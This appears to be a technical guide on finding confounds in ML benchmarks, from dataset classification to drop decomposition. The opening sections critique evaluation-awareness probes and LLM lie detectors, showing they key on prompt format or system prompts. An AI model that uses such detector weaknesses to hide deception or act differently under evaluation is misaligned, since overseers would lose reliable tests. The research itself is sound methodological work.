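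Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately. Ordinary chat requests, rewritten by a language model as benchmark questions, supplied deployment prompts in benchmark format. Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark called MuTual supplied evaluation prompts in casual format. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the original chat requests, which had a median of 248 and 113 characters. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

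| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe, trained on the first and third groups, evidently relied on format. Rewriting the chat requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style. The rewriting initially introduced another artefact, because some of the new questions included answers. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, which understated its reliance on format.

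The second probe no longer relied on format, but it may not have learned to recognise evaluation. All the deployment prompts began as requests from one collection of chats, and all the casual evaluation prompts came from MuTual, so a probe could still do well by recognising the typical content of each dataset. Testing it on a second source of casual evaluation prompts would help, as would testing it on a second source of chats.

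Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models directly whether a text came from an evaluation. The best of 37 open models had an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, while the best model on Devbunova's prompts had an AUC of 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. The two sets of prompts differ in more than the control for format, so that control may not explain the whole decline. But both models misclassified nearly all benchmark-style deployment prompts, which suggests that format is the main cause.

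Nayan and colleagues also trained probes on questions from a third dataset and tested them on reworded versions of held-out questions. The probes kept an AUC of at least 0.98, even where a model's own answers became much less accurate. The researchers conclude that models represent the distinction in a way that doesn't depend on format. That may be true, but a probe could also rely on differences in content between the two classes, because rewording a question preserves its content.

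*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids most of these differences by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task and matched style, length and topic. The prompts in a pair differ only in the wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. The probe could still be detecting explicit words such as "benchmark", which a realistic evaluation wouldn't contain.

### Detectors of deceptive answers

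Datasets for training lie detectors have a similar problem. Researchers often get honest and dishonest answers by giving a model different system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. A detector trained on these answers can learn to identify which prompt the model was given instead of whether it lied.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing detectors on questions such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Models gave true answers as a helpful assistant and false ones in the role of, say, a conspiracy theorist. In this first test, the system prompt alone predicted whether an answer was true. In a second test, the researchers placed the same true and false answers after the same conspiracy theorist's prompt. These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

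| Detector | Different system prompts | Same system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Zou RepE | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Cundy DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| New detector | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The training data help explain the differences. The first three detectors learned from examples in which the label correlated with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. DolusChat learned from true and false answers to identical prompts, and its score barely changed.

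Two of the detectors scored well below 0.5, although losing a shortcut should only have brought them down to that level, which is chance. Matching the system prompts had introduced new confounds. After a conspiracy theorist's prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one and goes against the instructions. A detector that treats either property as a sign of lying will therefore score the true answer as more dishonest than the false one.

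To test for disobedience separately, von Klinski and colleagues asked for sums with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Seven of the eight existing detectors scored below chance, including DolusChat at 0.032. The eighth scored 0.956, but it had ranked answers backwards in the first test as well.

They trained the new detector on simple facts, including cases where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. It had a perfect score on the sums, as expected, since its training data targeted that confound. Its score of 0.976 with matched system prompts is more informative, because it had not trained on the personas. Larger training sets can also break such correlations. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes 163,016 transcripts, many of which pair an honest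 or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply to a follow-up question, in all four combinations.

Removing the known confounds may still leave others. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie detector was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for specific confounds but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a system prompt.

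## Testing a finished benchmark for unintended differences

Matching prompts, file formats or answer sizes removes only the artefacts that a builder has thought of. To look for others, the builder can test the finished datasets, in roughly this order:

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones | The sets differ in some way | Little, unless the classifier is strong and has plenty of data |
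| Equalise a suspected difference and measure the drop again | The difference, or something removed with it, affects accuracy | The difference does little harm to the models tested |
| Train on parts of the image without the object | Irrelevant parts of the image give away the label | Only that those particular parts do not |
| Train on some of the new examples | The new examples teach the model something it lacked | The new examples may be harder, or too few to learn from |

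### Name That Dataset

The first test is to train a classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. Torralba and Efros introduced it as a game called Name That Dataset, and it is now usually called dataset classification. If two datasets are random samples from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on examples it hasn't seen.

In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right for 39% of the test images, compared with 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data. To check whether the datasets differed in more than their choice of scenes, they repeated the test on cars cropped from the images in five of them. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. For example, Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from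 the side, while small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the game with much larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. They used YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which pair images from across the web with text. A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Twenty researchers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

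Liu and He also ran a control that any such test should include. They divided YFCC at random into three pseudo-datasets and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could perfectly memorise up to 10,000 training images per set, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level for three sets. The procedure therefore found no difference when there was none.

A low score on real datasets is harder to interpret. A network trained on only 10,000 images per collection, without data augmentation (random crops and distortions that make memorising harder), told YFCC, CC and DataComp apart with 43.2% accuracy. A builder with a few thousand images could easily get a score near chance on datasets that a better-trained network would separate.

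### Traces of the original image size

A high score doesn't show which differences the classifier uses. Liu and He suspected that theirs relied on low-level signatures such as compression, so they corrupted the training and test images and retrained it. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% with altered colours, added noise or blur, and was still 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network uses more than low-level signatures. Its features were also somewhat useful for recognising objects, as a linear classifier trained on them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 6.7% for features from a network with random weights.

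*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) disputes this reading. Saleknia and Sabokrou point out that one of Liu and He's networks reached 72.4% with only 7,000 parameters. It seems unlikely that such a small network understands the content of photographs so much better than people do.

Their alternative explanation is image size. The collections contain images of different sizes, which researchers resize to 224 by 224 pixels before training. Enlarging a 100-pixel image leaves it smooth, because the software has to fill in the missing pixels, while shrinking a 640-pixel image leaves fine, sharp detail. The resized images therefore still carry traces of their original size.

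To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks on YFCC, CC and DataComp, which reached 84 to 87%. They then ran several experiments:

- They generated textures with no recognisable content. One network assigned 808 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size there, but only 226 when they were 640 pixels wide. It assigned 510 of the larger textures to CC, where that size is common.
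- They shrank every image to 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which should weaken the traces. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
- They shrank or enlarged each image to 224 pixels, returned it to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained only on these residual images reached 88 to 89%, more than on the ordinary images.

The textures are the most convincing evidence, because changing their size changed which dataset the network chose. The 808 alone would prove little, since a network that has to choose among three datasets must assign even meaningless images to one of them. The other two experiments are less clear. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels also destroys real detail. Residual images still contain the outlines of objects, because resizing alters edges most. The residual images show that the side effects of resizing are enough to identify a dataset, but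 a network trained on ordinary images could also use other cues.

Liu and He's results suggest that it does. Their network, trained on a hundred times as many images, still reached 78.4% on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. That reduction should weaken the traces even more than the two-step resizing did.

Saleknia and Sabokrou therefore tried to measure differences in content separately. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to give similar features to different crops and distortions of the same image. They grouped the images into three clusters by these features, without using the dataset labels, and then matched clusters to datasets in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. This gave an accuracy of 47%, much closer to chance than to the 85% that trained classifiers reached. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

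Clustering seems insensitive to image size. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, then tried to separate the enlarged copies from the originals. Clustering scored 50%, which is chance, while a linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features scored 77%.

But clustering can also miss real differences in content, because it finds the largest divisions among the images. Suppose two datasets each contain half dogs and half cars, but the dogs are all puppies in one and all adults in the other. Two clusters would probably separate the dogs from the cars. Each cluster would then contain equal numbers from both datasets, so using the clusters to predict which dataset an image came from would give 50% accuracy. A trained classifier could reach 75% by getting every dog right and guessing on the cars. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten clusters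 without finding a clearly better match to the datasets, but web collections contain far more than ten kinds of image.

The 47% is therefore best read as a minimum for differences in content. The correctly clustered images mostly showed people, clothes and interiors in CC, products and logos in DataComp, and landscapes and streets in YFCC. A linear classifier on the same features reached 67% on the three collections, but the enlarged copies show that some of that comes from image size. Image size probably explains a good deal of Liu and He's 84.7%, and content explains some of the rest, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

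### From a difference to an effect on accuracy

For a benchmark, whether a difference affects accuracy matters more than whether a classifier can detect it. For example, an invisible mark in the corner of every new image would let a classifier separate the two sets perfectly without making any object harder to recognise.

The opposite can also happen, since a barely detectable difference can be large enough to matter. Suppose a model is right on 93% of the old examples and 85% of the new ones. Someone could use the model itself to guess where an example came from, by answering "old" whenever the model is right and "new" whenever it is wrong. With equal numbers of each, these guesses would be correct for 93% of the old examples and 15% of the new ones, or 54% overall. In general,

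accuracy of these guesses = 50% + drop / 2

A difference that allows only 54% accuracy in dataset classification can therefore accompany a drop of 8 points. To rule out such a drop, a builder would have to show that no classifier can reach 54%, and one classifier's failure to reach it is weak evidence that none can.

Dataset classifiers, which guess which dataset an example came from, usually receive only the image and not its label. If the new dataset has more wrong labels, a model's accuracy will fall even if the images are exactly alike. Giving the classifier the label along with the image lets it detect this kind of difference.

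Many benchmarks contain sets that *should* be easy to tell apart. A classifier will separate X-rays of children from X-rays of adults whether or not there are any artefacts, so the useful comparison is between the source and a control set. In a replication such as ImageNet-V2, the builder can compare the old and new sets directly.

Once dataset classification has revealed a difference, the next step is to equalise the suspected cue and measure the drop in score again. Suppose a model scores 90% on a source with mostly large images and 78% on a target with mostly small ones. The builder shrinks every image in both sets to the same small size, enlarges them all in the same way, retrains the model on the resized source images, and gets 86% on the source and 81% on the target. The drop is now 5 points instead of 12, so image size, or something that shrinking removed along with it, probably contributed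 to the original drop. If the drop had stayed at 12, the builder could stop worrying about image size, even if a classifier can easily detect it.

Shrinking the images also makes the task harder, which can itself change the drop. The builder can instead keep the files as they are and select images from both sets so that the original sizes have the same distribution in both. But this selection could also change the content, because small web images may show products more often. If both methods give a similar drop, the result is more trustworthy.

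Saleknia and Sabokrou equalised image size only for dataset classification, so their results don't show whether image size affects how well models recognise objects. Grommelt and colleagues did test the effect on their intended task, detecting generated images.

A builder can stop equalising the sets when matching the remaining plausible cues no longer changes the performance drop, even if a classifier can still tell the sets apart. Saleknia and Sabokrou compare equalising until the classifier fails to Whac-A-Mole, because a classifier deprived of one cue will find another. Each round of matching also discards data or detail.

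### Parts of the image without the object

Dataset classification compares two datasets, but an artefact can also link images to labels within one dataset and so inflate the source score. To detect this with a negative control, the builder can remove everything that should matter for the task, then train a classifier to predict the labels from what is left. If there is no such artefact, the classifier's accuracy should be no better than chance.

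*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes experiments in which Dhar and Shamir cut a 20 by 20 pixel square from the top left corner of each image. In Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset, these squares contain no part of the face and look blank. A network trained only on the squares identified the person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance. A network trained on the same kind of squares from Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images in eight classes, was correct about 30.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

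The effect is usually strongest in datasets recorded under controlled conditions. If a photographer takes all the pictures of one person in a single session, the lighting and camera noise may be enough to identify the session, and therefore the person. Photographs gathered from many websites don't share an origin in this way, though their backgrounds may still be linked to the class.

A result above chance proves that the irrelevant part of the image contains information about the label but, as with hospitals in pathology, it doesn't prove that a network trained on whole images relies on that information. The builder can check by pasting the corner of one person's photograph onto another's, and if the original network's answers change, it relies on the corner.

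If a classifier does no better than chance on one part of the images, other parts may still contain unintended differences. Erukude and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which heat maps showed the regions that most influenced each network's answer. The networks often relied on areas outside the lungs, and sometimes outside the body, including printed text. Testing a blank square from a corner without text would have missed this. Heat maps can therefore help a benchmark's builder choose which regions to test.

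The background also has to be irrelevant, unlike the snow behind a wild polar bear, and some images have no blank background. For these, Erukude and colleagues propose transforming the whole image, for example with a median filter, which smooths out fine noise. Such transformations should affect visible objects and background noise differently, so changes in a network's accuracy may show whether it uses the objects or the noise.

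For a distribution shift benchmark, the control is more useful if the builder trains on squares from the source and tests on squares from both the source and the target. If accuracy is well above chance on the source but at chance on the target, the target lacks a shortcut that the source provides, and losing it may explain part of the benchmark's accuracy drop. If accuracy is equally high on both, the shortcut also works on the target and could hide a real weakness in the models being tested.

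### Training on some of the new images

In the last test, the builder adds some of the new examples to the training data. If the new examples differ in kind from the old ones, the model should do better on the remaining new examples.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, tried this on the replication of CIFAR-10 that they had matched by keyword, now known as CIFAR-10.1. In the paper's main results, a VGG network scored 93.6% on the old test set and 85.3% on the new one. They added 1,010 of the new images to the 50,000 original training images, retrained the network and tested it on the other 1,011. Two random splits gave 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They took the small gain as further evidence against a large distribution shift. The gain may even be zero, since the network had already scored 85.3% in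 the main results without the extra images.

The experiment can't rule out much, for several reasons. With 1,011 test images, an accuracy of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,011) ≈ 0.022

A gain of 2 points, about a quarter of the drop, could easily have gone unnoticed. The new images also made up only 2% of the training data, or about 100 per class, which may be too few to teach the network anything. A positive control would show whether the test can detect a difference. For example, the builder could blur all the new images, add 1,010 of them to the training data, and see whether accuracy on the other blurred images rises.

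Even with enough data, a negative result would not prove that the two sets are alike. Retraining may help little, as with ObjectNet, if the new images are hard because the objects are small or partly hidden.

Recht and colleagues also tested whether CIFAR-10's original test set was unusual. They shuffled the training and test images into five new splits and retrained three models on each. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the original scores, so the original test images were no easier than the rest of CIFAR-10. This check needs few resources and is worth running first, but it can't reveal an artefact present throughout CIFAR-10, such as its many near-duplicates.

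### Tests that do tell the two sets apart

Statisticians call a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution a two-sample test. Dataset classification is one example. Another is based on a similarity function *k*, which is large for two images that are alike. Write *x* and *x′* for two old images and *y* and *y′* for two new ones. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is defined by

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

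If the sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result differs from zero only by chance. The tester shuffles the images between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time to see how large it can get by chance. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as a detected difference.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) describes a version that learns the similarity function with a neural network, so that the function picks up whatever distinguishes the sets. Trained on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 and tested on 1,031 from each, it detected a difference in 74% of runs. If the sets were alike, it would do so in about 5% of runs. A test based on the accuracy of a dataset classifier detected the difference in 45% of runs, and the weakest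 of the six methods detected it in 17%.

According to the same paper, Recht and colleagues tried a similar classifier test in their later work and found no significant difference. This is unsurprising given those detection rates. The paper also notes that the models' drop in accuracy already shows that images and labels, taken together, differ between the sets, while these tests examine only the images.

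More data makes a negative result more informative, and the additional images can all come from the old dataset, which is usually much larger. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, worked out how to use samples of different sizes in the MMD test. They trained on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and an increasing number from CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the test detected the difference:

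| CIFAR-10 images used in training | Equal numbers in the final test | More CIFAR-10 images in the final test too |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 72% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 75% | 98% |
| 8,000 | 82% | 99.9% |

The 6-point gap in the first row is probably noise, because that row uses equal numbers throughout. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, the test almost always detected the difference. With 1,000 images from each set, a benchmark builder would have missed it about a third of the time and might have concluded that the replication had succeeded.

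In *AutoSciDACT*, Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer difference. They trained a network to summarise each image in four numbers, then compared 8,500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set with 1,500 from CIFAR-10.1. As a baseline, they compared the 8,500 with the remaining 1,500 CIFAR-10 test images. They repeated this 500 times at each of six settings of the statistical test. The difference was 2.2 standard deviations at the least sensitive setting and more than 10 at the other five. The largest values rely on a fitted curve, because 500 repetitions can't measure differences beyond about 2.9 standard deviations.

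By the same test, computer-generated imitations of CIFAR-10 images were at most about 2.3 standard deviations from the originals. They were closer to CIFAR-10 than the real photographs that Recht and colleagues had carefully matched to it.

These results show that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 differ, but not that they differ in style or subject. Bright-Thonney and colleagues had trained their network to separate CIFAR-10's ten classes, so its summary of a hard-to-classify image will tend to fall between classes. The test may therefore be detecting the same hard images that lower the models' accuracy. That would fit the small gain from retraining, since a model needn't learn much that is new from harder images.

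A larger replication makes it possible to separate the two explanations. Lu, Nott and colleagues prepared *CIFAR 10.2*, which has 10,000 new training images and 2,000 new test images, for a paper called "Harder or Different?". A builder can train one network on the new training images and another on 10,000 old ones, test both on the old and new test sets, and divide the drop into difficulty and novelty with the formula used for BREEDS.

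## Dividing a measured drop among its causes

Sometimes a test reveals an artefact that a benchmark's builder can no longer remove, perhaps because a hospital has replaced its scanner. The builder can still try to estimate how much of the measured drop the artefact caused.

### A model that has seen the target

An accuracy drop includes any difference in difficulty between the two test sets, as the formula used for BREEDS shows. *Wilds* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, therefore recommends keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data. In its wheat dataset, for example, some regions grow wheat more densely, and tightly packed heads can be hard to detect even for a model trained on images from those regions.

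*Wilds* defines five baselines to compare with the score of a source-trained model on the target:

| Baseline | Trained on | Tested on | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | Needs as much training data from the target as from the source |
| Mixed-to-test | Source and target | Target | The model has to fit both, which may lower its score |
| Train-to-train | Source | Source | Ignores differences in difficulty |
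| Average | Source | All groups, instead of the worst one | Ignores differences in difficulty |
| Random split | Shuffled data | Shuffled data | Ignores differences in difficulty |

Test-to-test is the cleanest comparison, but *Wilds* doesn't use it for any of its datasets because the target sets are too small. Where possible, it uses mixed-to-test, usually replacing some source examples with target examples to keep the training set about the same size.

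In FMoW-wilds, models identify land use in satellite images, with source images from before 2013 and target images from 2016 or later. The score is a model's accuracy in the world region, out of five, where it does worst. On the target images, the source-trained model scored 32.3% and a model trained on images from both periods scored 48.6%. The score on held-out source images appears to have been about 57.4%. The formula used for BREEDS then divides the drop of about 25 points into 9 for difficulty and 16 for the shift. The 9 may be too high, because the mixed model had to fit both periods. The worst region may also differ between the scores.

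These 16 points can still include artefacts. A model trained at hospital B learns about B's patients, scanner and annotators, so its advantage over a model from hospital A reflects all three. It may also learn shortcuts that work only at B. Random label errors, by contrast, largely cancel out because they lower both models' scores on the target.

*Wilds* falls back on train-to-train when many similar sources are available and the target sources are chosen at random. In its wildlife dataset, 243 camera traps supply the training images, 32 others a validation set and 48 more the test set. Random assignment should make the sets about equally hard, but with so few cameras they still differed somewhat. Average accuracy was 75.7% on new images from the training cameras, 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras. The drop was therefore 13 points on the validation cameras but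 only about 4 on the test cameras. The F1 scores ranked the two groups in the opposite order, with 37.4 on the validation cameras and 31.0 on the test cameras. *Wilds* attributes this partly to differences in which animals, and how many empty pictures, each group contains.

### Three parts of a drop

Another approach uses a single model and compares similar examples from the two datasets. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, call their version DISDE. It divides a drop into three parts:

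- hard examples that also occur in the source are more common in the target
- the relation between inputs and labels has changed
- the target contains inputs that were rare or absent in the source

Suppose a model trained at hospital A has an error rate of 9% there and 25% at hospital B:

| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Shared mix | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 75% | 25% | 60% | 4% | 9% |
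| Older adults | 25% | 25% | 40% | 24% | 29% |
| Children | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 31% |

We can compare the hospitals directly only for patients that both of them see. DISDE therefore constructs a shared mix, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the shares of patients of kind *x* at A and B, the shared mix is

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

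For younger adults this gives 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875, and for older adults 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 60% and 40%. We can now go from A to B in three steps, changing either the mix of patients or the error rates each time:

| Mix of patients | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9% | |
| Shared | A | 12% | +3: more hard examples |
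| Shared | B | 17% | +5: changed relation |
| B | B | 25% | +8: rare or unseen inputs |

The boundary between the first and last parts is somewhat arbitrary. Older adults make up half of B's adults but only 40% of the shared mix, and this difference accounts for 2 of the last 8 points. Another reasonable definition of the shared mix, *s*(*x*) ∝ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)), would divide the drop into 5, 5 and 6 points. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend much on the definition, but they warn against giving too much weight to the split between the first and last parts.

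Real inputs rarely fall into three distinct kinds, so DISDE uses dataset classification, in which a classifier estimates the probability that each example comes from the target. If the two datasets are the same size, a source example's weight is this probability and a target example's weight is one minus it. A younger adult gets a weight of 0.25 at A and 0.75 at B, and a child at B gets 0. Weighting the model's errors this way gives the two middle rows of the table.

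Cai and colleagues tested the method on drops whose cause they already knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, without giving it their education. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relation between inputs and labels and about 2 points to the other two parts. When they retrained the model on West Virginia data that included education, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or younger, and DISDE correctly attributed nearly all of a 17-point drop to inputs that were rare or unseen in training.

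### What the parts depend on

The result depends on how the examples are described. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to two models for satellite images from FMoW-wilds, describing each image by the features in the model's last hidden layer. One model was trained in the standard way and the other with DANN, a method designed to make source and target features indistinguishable.

| Part of the drop | Standard training | DANN |
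|---|---|---|
| More hard examples | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed relation | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or unseen inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

Both models lost about 7 points on the same images, but a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for none of the standard model's loss and most of DANN's. DANN had made the features of the two periods look alike without making them equally informative about land use. Whether the relation changed therefore depends on how the model represents the inputs as well as on the data.

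A benchmark builder can choose which description to use. If it is the raw X-ray, a classifier may recognise B's scanner in every image, which leaves no shared mix to compare. If it is the patient's age, sex and severity of illness, the hospitals overlap, and the effects of the scanner and of different labelling both count as part of the changed relation. So does everything else the description leaves out, such as B's patients being sicker in ways nobody recorded. The ImageNet-V2 decomposition by Engstrom and colleagues similarly uses selection frequency as the description.

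DISDE needs labelled examples from both datasets, enough overlap between them, and a classifier with accurate probabilities. It also needs a score that is an average over individual examples, which rules out F1 and worst-region accuracy. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides the drop in more detail, provides confidence intervals, and doesn't require detailed knowledge of what causes what. It also assumes overlap, and for images or text it needs a simpler description of each example.

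### When the visible difference isn't the cause

Behavioural scientists face a similar problem when a repeated experiment gives a different result. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, divide the discrepancy into chance (including publication bias), differences in the participants' recorded characteristics, differences in how the treatment affected intermediate variables such as mood, and a remainder. They reweight the new participants to resemble the original ones and check how much of the discrepancy disappears. The remainder includes the effects of changes in procedure, which would correspond to collection artefacts in a benchmark.

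In one experiment, 82 Dutch students watched a video of a car crash. Those who then moved their eyes from side to side while thinking about the crash answered 1.14 fewer questions correctly than the others. In a replication with 120 students in California, the difference was only 0.09. The second team pointed out that its participants were more depressed. More than 13% of them had moderate or severe scores, compared with none of the Dutch students. Yet matching the groups on depression, age, sex and several other measures barely reduced the gap between the two results, so the cause was apparently something that neither team had recorded.

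Recorded differences also explained little in the other two experiments, although chance could account for the discrepancies there. In one of them, on sharing news about COVID-19, reweighting seemed to halve the discrepancy for true headlines and for false ones, though the halving was not statistically significant. These effects largely cancelled out in the main result, the difference between true and false headlines, so reweighting barely changed it.

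Matching can even widen the gap between two results. Jin and colleagues simulate a reading exercise that works much better for students who know calculus. Every student in the original study has taken calculus, but only about half of those in the replication have, mostly the older ones. The original students are younger, so matching on age gives more weight to students without calculus and moves the two results further apart. A benchmark builder who matches image size or sentence length could likewise widen a difference in something they didn't record.

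### Faults in the pipeline

Reweighting can also go wrong when recorded values have changed meaning. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one simulated scenario, customers really become less active. In another, a database fault records half of them as having no activity. Recorded activity falls in both scenarios, but in the second many of the "inactive" customers are still listening.

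Leest and colleagues estimated the model's new F1 score by reweighting older, labelled customer records to match the new ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the database was faulty. With the faulty database, assuming that the score hadn't changed would have been off by only 0.09.

They solve this by reproducing each cause on the older data. For example, they use the pipeline's logs to find how often a database lookup failed, then make lookups fail equally often for the older customers. They then reweight those customers to match the new population, using only features that the fault left intact. On twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 2.6 points with both steps, 3.8 with reweighting alone and 4.0 with only the faults reproduced. In these tests, they already knew which faults had occurred.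 When there were several faults at once, the estimates were worse if some of them were not identified.

The share of customers a fault affected was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In a simulation of twelve weeks of the music service, a failed lookup affected a large share of customers in one week, but repairing it would have helped little.

For a benchmark, the equivalent is to pass the source test set through the target's processing, such as its JPEG compression, and measure the drop again. This produces a control set without new data, but it works only for steps that software can repeat, which excludes human annotation.

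### Accuracy above the line

Comparing models' robustness may not require explaining the whole drop, since all the models face the same artefacts. But the size of the drop is a poor basis for comparison. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses more but is still more accurate on the target, and its larger drop might be normal for a model with 90% source accuracy.

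To find out what is normal, the paper plots source accuracy against target accuracy for many ordinary models and fits a line. The line is straight on a logit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%:

logit(expected target accuracy) = *a* + *b* × logit(source accuracy), where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*))

A model's effective robustness is its target accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. If ordinary models that score 80% on the source score 67% on the target, and those that score 90% on the source score 80% on the target, then the first model above has an effective robustness of +8 points and the second has −4 points.

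On ImageNet-V2 the line fits almost perfectly, and few models rise above it. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and the best of them, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, was only 2.1 points above the line. A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on the source. On a test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images were 6.7 points above the line on average, but 8.5 points less accurate on the target than comparable models without this training. The paper therefore also reports the difference in target accuracy, which it calls relative robustness.

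### Which artefacts change the ranking

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines for many other shifts, including replications of CIFAR-10, simulated fog and satellite images from later years. They explain how a line can arise with a simple model of two classes, whose examples scatter around two centres. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For linear classifiers with many input features,

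Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If α/γ is one half, a classifier that scores 97.7% on the source scores 84.1% on the target, and one that scores 84.1% on the source scores 69.1% on the target. The weaker classifier loses slightly more (15.0 points against 13.6), but the ranking stays the same.

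The cause can't be identified from the line, because the line depends on α and γ only through their ratio, α/γ. A noisy scanner that doubles the scatter gives the same slope as a group of patients whose disease leaves signs half as strong. Scanner noise of this kind and random labelling mistakes both inflate every model's drop but leave effective robustness meaningful. For example, if 10% of the target labels are wrong and no model predicts those wrong labels, scores of 80% and 70% become 72% and 63%.

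The theory can also be used to predict which artefacts will favour some models. The random direction of the shift must be independent of the models tested. Adversarial filtering violates this condition, and so can pretraining if the extra data contain information about the target. The scatter of the data must also keep its shape. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, source accuracy predicted target accuracy poorly (*R*² = 0.44). When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, *R*² rose to 0.93. A new camera that adds its own kind of noise could therefore change which model looks best.

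Models trained on neither dataset can help to separate the drop caused by harder images from the drop caused by images that differ from the training data. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 and its replication, CIFAR-10.2, restricting the models' answers to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These models still did worse on the replication, but their accuracy fell by less than that of similarly accurate models trained on CIFAR-10. The new images are therefore harder, at least for current methods, and models trained on CIFAR-10 are also partly adapted to the old images.

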